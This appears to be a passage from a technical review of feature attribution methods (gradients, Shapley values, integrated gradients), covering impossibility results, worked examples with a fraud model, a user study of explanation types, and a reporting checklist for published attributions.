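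Bilodeau and colleagues also claim to prove that the gradient can always detect whether a model is sensitive to sufficiently small changes, though how small the changes must be depends on the model. The constant function 0 and the function C(x − 1)² both have a gradient of zero at x = 1, but for any fixed interval around 1, a large enough C makes the second function vary strongly inside it. The gradient can therefore also fail in the worst case over a rich class of models when the interval is fixed.

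Their main recommendation is to skip attribution. A user who wants to know how the output responds to a feature can change the feature and run the model again, which often takes less computation as well. Their SHAP calculation for tabular data used 100 baselines and 500 sampled sets, or about 50,000 combinations for one explanation, while trying 20 values of each of ten features takes 200 runs.

Testing how a model responds when several features change together is harder. If the model's output can't change faster than a known rate, any region where it responds has a minimum size, so enough random trials will probably find it. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten pixels and a maximum slope of 1, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect a change of more than 1% in the output when the pixels change by 5%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of runs needed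 grows exponentially with the number of features.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) responds with another impossibility result. It considers very simple functions with a single group of correlated features and shows that a linear attribution can't represent them, but an attribution to groups of features can. It calls this result bleaker than the earlier theorem, which it says relies on complex functions and offers no clear way forward. Both criticisms of the earlier theorem are unfair, since the example above needs only two straight pieces, and running the model repeatedly is a way forward, though it takes a lot of computation. The earlier theorem also still applies to grouped features, because Bilodeau and colleagues prove a version for several features at once, and a single number for a group still depends on the model's output at the baseline.

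### Features that don't affect the decision

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* argues more broadly that the Shapley value has mathematical properties people may not want in an explanation, and that the results fall short of established accounts of what people expect from one. It advises against Shapley explanations except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

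The loan applicant without a diploma is in such a setting when the baseline differs from her only in having one. The size of the diploma's contribution is then the amount her score would gain if she had one. The objection is stronger when the baseline differs from her in several ways.

Huang and Marques-Silva state the objection precisely in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They compare Shapley values with rules of the form "if these features have these values, the output is this". A rule is irreducible if dropping any of its conditions would make it false, and a feature is relevant to a prediction if it appears in at least one irreducible rule for that prediction. They show that an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero Shapley value and a relevant one can have a value of zero, even in the same explanation. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023)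 proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables.

A small fraud model shows how this happens. It flags a payment that is large or made abroad, unless the payment is abroad and the cardholder has given notice of travel. The payment being explained is large, abroad and covered by a notice, so the model doesn't flag it. The baseline is a small payment at home with no notice, which the model doesn't flag either.

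| Feature | Shapley value | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Abroad | 0 | Yes |
| Travel notice | −½ | Yes |
| Large amount | +½ | No |

The only irreducible rule is that a payment abroad with a travel notice isn't flagged, whatever the amount. But in half of the six orders, the large amount is switched on before "abroad" and raises the output from 0 to 1. "Abroad" raises the output in two orders and lowers it in two others, so its contributions cancel.

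The Shapley values would mislead a fraud analyst who asks why the model let this payment through, because "abroad" is half of the reason and gets a value of zero. Huang and Marques-Silva are right that Shapley values don't measure relevance in their sense, but whether this makes the values inadequate depends on the question. An analyst who asks how the payment's features raised or lowered the score, starting from an ordinary payment, might well want to know that the large amount counted against the payment and the notice counted in its favour.

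To fix this, Huang and Marques-Silva propose a measure of importance that respects relevance. They expect it to be efficient to compute for some models, such as decision trees, if the user starts from contrastive explanations, which identify changes that would alter the prediction. In the fraud model, either removing the notice or moving the payment home would get the payment flagged, but reducing the amount would not. Such a measure avoids the misleading zero, but impossible inputs can affect which features count as relevant, because a rule must hold for every value of the features it leaves out, including combinations that never occur in the data.

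### What the usual axioms force

The axioms themselves may be the problem. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that completeness, dummy and linearity together leave too little freedom. If a model depends on only one feature, completeness and dummy give the entire change in output to that feature. For any smooth model, adding linearity gives

φ(x, f) = ∇f(x0) ⊙ (x − x') + φ(x, R)

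Here ∇f(x0) is the gradient at any chosen point x0, and ⊙ multiplies each feature's gradient by that feature's change from the baseline. R is the difference between the model and its linear approximation at x0. If the model is linear, R is zero and every method that satisfies the axioms gives the same contributions.

For the product ab at (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the gradient term taken at (1, 1) gives 1 to each feature. The remainder, (a − 1)(b − 1), falls from 1 at the baseline to 0 at the input. By symmetry, each feature gets half of this change, −½, so its total is ½. If the gradient is taken at (½, ½) instead, the gradient term gives ½ to each feature and the remainder contributes nothing.

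Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that the contributions from the remainder have length at most LdM/2, where M is the model's greatest curvature, d is the number of features, and L limits how much the contributions can change when the model changes slightly. They suggest that known faults of multiplying the gradient by the input, such as tending to act as an edge detector, may therefore also affect every method that satisfies the axioms.

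This is plausible for nearly linear models but doesn't follow for other models. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph has about 150,000 features, so the limit is about 75,000 times LM, and the remainder could be far larger than the first term. Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients both satisfy these axioms but divide ab² differently.

An alternative method keeps only linearity and builds attributions from very simple models, each of which returns 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it. The method sets what each feature should get for one such model, approximates the full model by a weighted sum of many of them, and adds up their attributions with the same weights. With two features a and b between 0 and 1, one natural choice gives a the model's average output over all values of b, with a held at its actual value.

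Without the other axioms, a feature that the model ignores can receive a nonzero contribution. For the model f = a, which ignores b, this choice of rectangles gives b a contribution of ½ at every input. That is the correct average of the output as a goes from 0 to 1, but readers who expect an unused feature to get zero would misread it. Other choices of rectangles reproduce several existing methods, so the user still has to choose which rectangles to use.

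### When two attributions disagree

Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between different methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means unrelated rankings. Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem.

A low correlation doesn't show that any of the methods is wrong. The gradient measures a slope and SHAP divides a difference from a baseline, so their rankings need not match. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking three things before reporting a disagreement: whether both methods explain the same output with the same features, whether they use the same baseline and treat absent features the same way, and how large each method's approximation error is.

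Even after these checks, the methods may divide the difference by different rules, as baseline Shapley and integrated gradients do for min(a, b). Both are exact there, so more computation won't bring them closer. Two runs of Kernel SHAP with different random seeds disagree because of sampling error, so they should converge as the number of sampled sets grows. Increasing the computation can therefore help show whether a disagreement comes from different rules or from error, except with methods such as Deep SHAP, whose error doesn't shrink.

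Agreement between methods doesn't prove that their explanations are accurate either. According to Sarpong and Commey, Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can train a model to discriminate against real people while LIME and Kernel SHAP both produce explanations that look harmless. The model detects the artificial inputs these methods create and behaves differently on them.

### What people do with the explanations

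An exact attribution can still be of no help to anyone. In their comparison of eight value functions, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues showed participants a risk model's score, a chart of the four largest contributions and short sentences based on those contributions. Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. For each case, participants decided whether there was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

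The design was blind and randomised. Each participant saw explanations from different value functions, and some cases had no explanation. The analysis adjusted for case difficulty and participant experience. The table gives the odds ratios for all eight versions. A ratio of 1 means no difference from cases without an explanation for accuracy and confidence, and no difference from the average over all explanations for clarity.

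| What replaces absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Means | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform random values | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Members of the population | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each feature drawn independently | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional distribution | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Inputs with a different outcome, found by search | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
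| Members with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the accuracy ratios differed reliably from 1, so the odds ratio of 1.58 for confidence is substantial by comparison. If participants had reported strong confidence in half their decisions without an explanation, they would have reported it in about 61% with the conditional version.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence" without improving performance. "Consistently" is too strong, since uniform random values had almost no effect on confidence and population members had only a small, uncertain one. The accuracy result is also imprecise. For the conditional version, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.4, which is compatible with a moderate benefit or harm.

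Drawing each feature independently produced the clearest explanations, even though, of the three versions based on the data's distribution, it creates the least realistic combinations of feature values. None of the common automatic measures of quality was positively associated with how clear people found the explanations or with their confidence, and explanations that concentrated on a few features were associated with lower confidence. A developer who chooses a method by its score on a deletion test therefore can't assume that people will find it clearer.

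### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for published attributions and illustrate it with a credit-risk model. The table summarises their example and lists what a reader would also need.

| Item | Entry in the example | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Boosted trees, probability of default | The prediction and the base value |
| 2. Features and display | 14 columns of the credit data | Whether the chart shows signed or absolute values |
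| 3. Baseline | 1,000 records from the training data | Why these are the right people to compare with |
| 4. Absent features | Interventional value function | Nothing |
| 5. Path or choice of sets | Exact TreeSHAP | Nothing |
| 6. Axioms | Shapley's axioms, missingness and consistency | Nothing |
| 7. Approximation error | None, because the calculation is exact | The error from using a sample of 1,000 records |
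| 8. Sanity check | Little similarity to contributions from a model with random weights | How to randomise trees, which have splits and leaf values instead of network weights |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0.012 | A stability measure, and a more suitable test of faithfulness |
| 10. Known problems | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 | The result with the two columns grouped |

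TreeSHAP is exact only for those 1,000 records. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2, the base value has a standard error of about 0.006.

The entry for faithfulness repeats one of the misreadings, because infidelity treats a contribution as the effect of a one-unit change. It adds random noise to the input, multiplies each feature's noise by that feature's contribution, and compares the total with the actual change in output. In the linear model 2a + 3b + 1, with the baseline (4, 1) and the input (5, 3), the contribution of b is 6. Changing b by 0.1 changes the output by 0.3, but infidelity compares this with 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 and counts the correct contribution as an error. A more suitable test sets some features to their baseline values and compares the drop in output with the sum of their contributions. For b the drop is 6, which equals its contribution. In a model with interactions,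 the difference between the drop and the sum would measure how much the additive form leaves out.

The checklist also has no entry for the decision the reader wants to make. An applicant who asks whether paying off a debt would get the loan approved needs the model's output with the lower debt, which none of the ten items requires.
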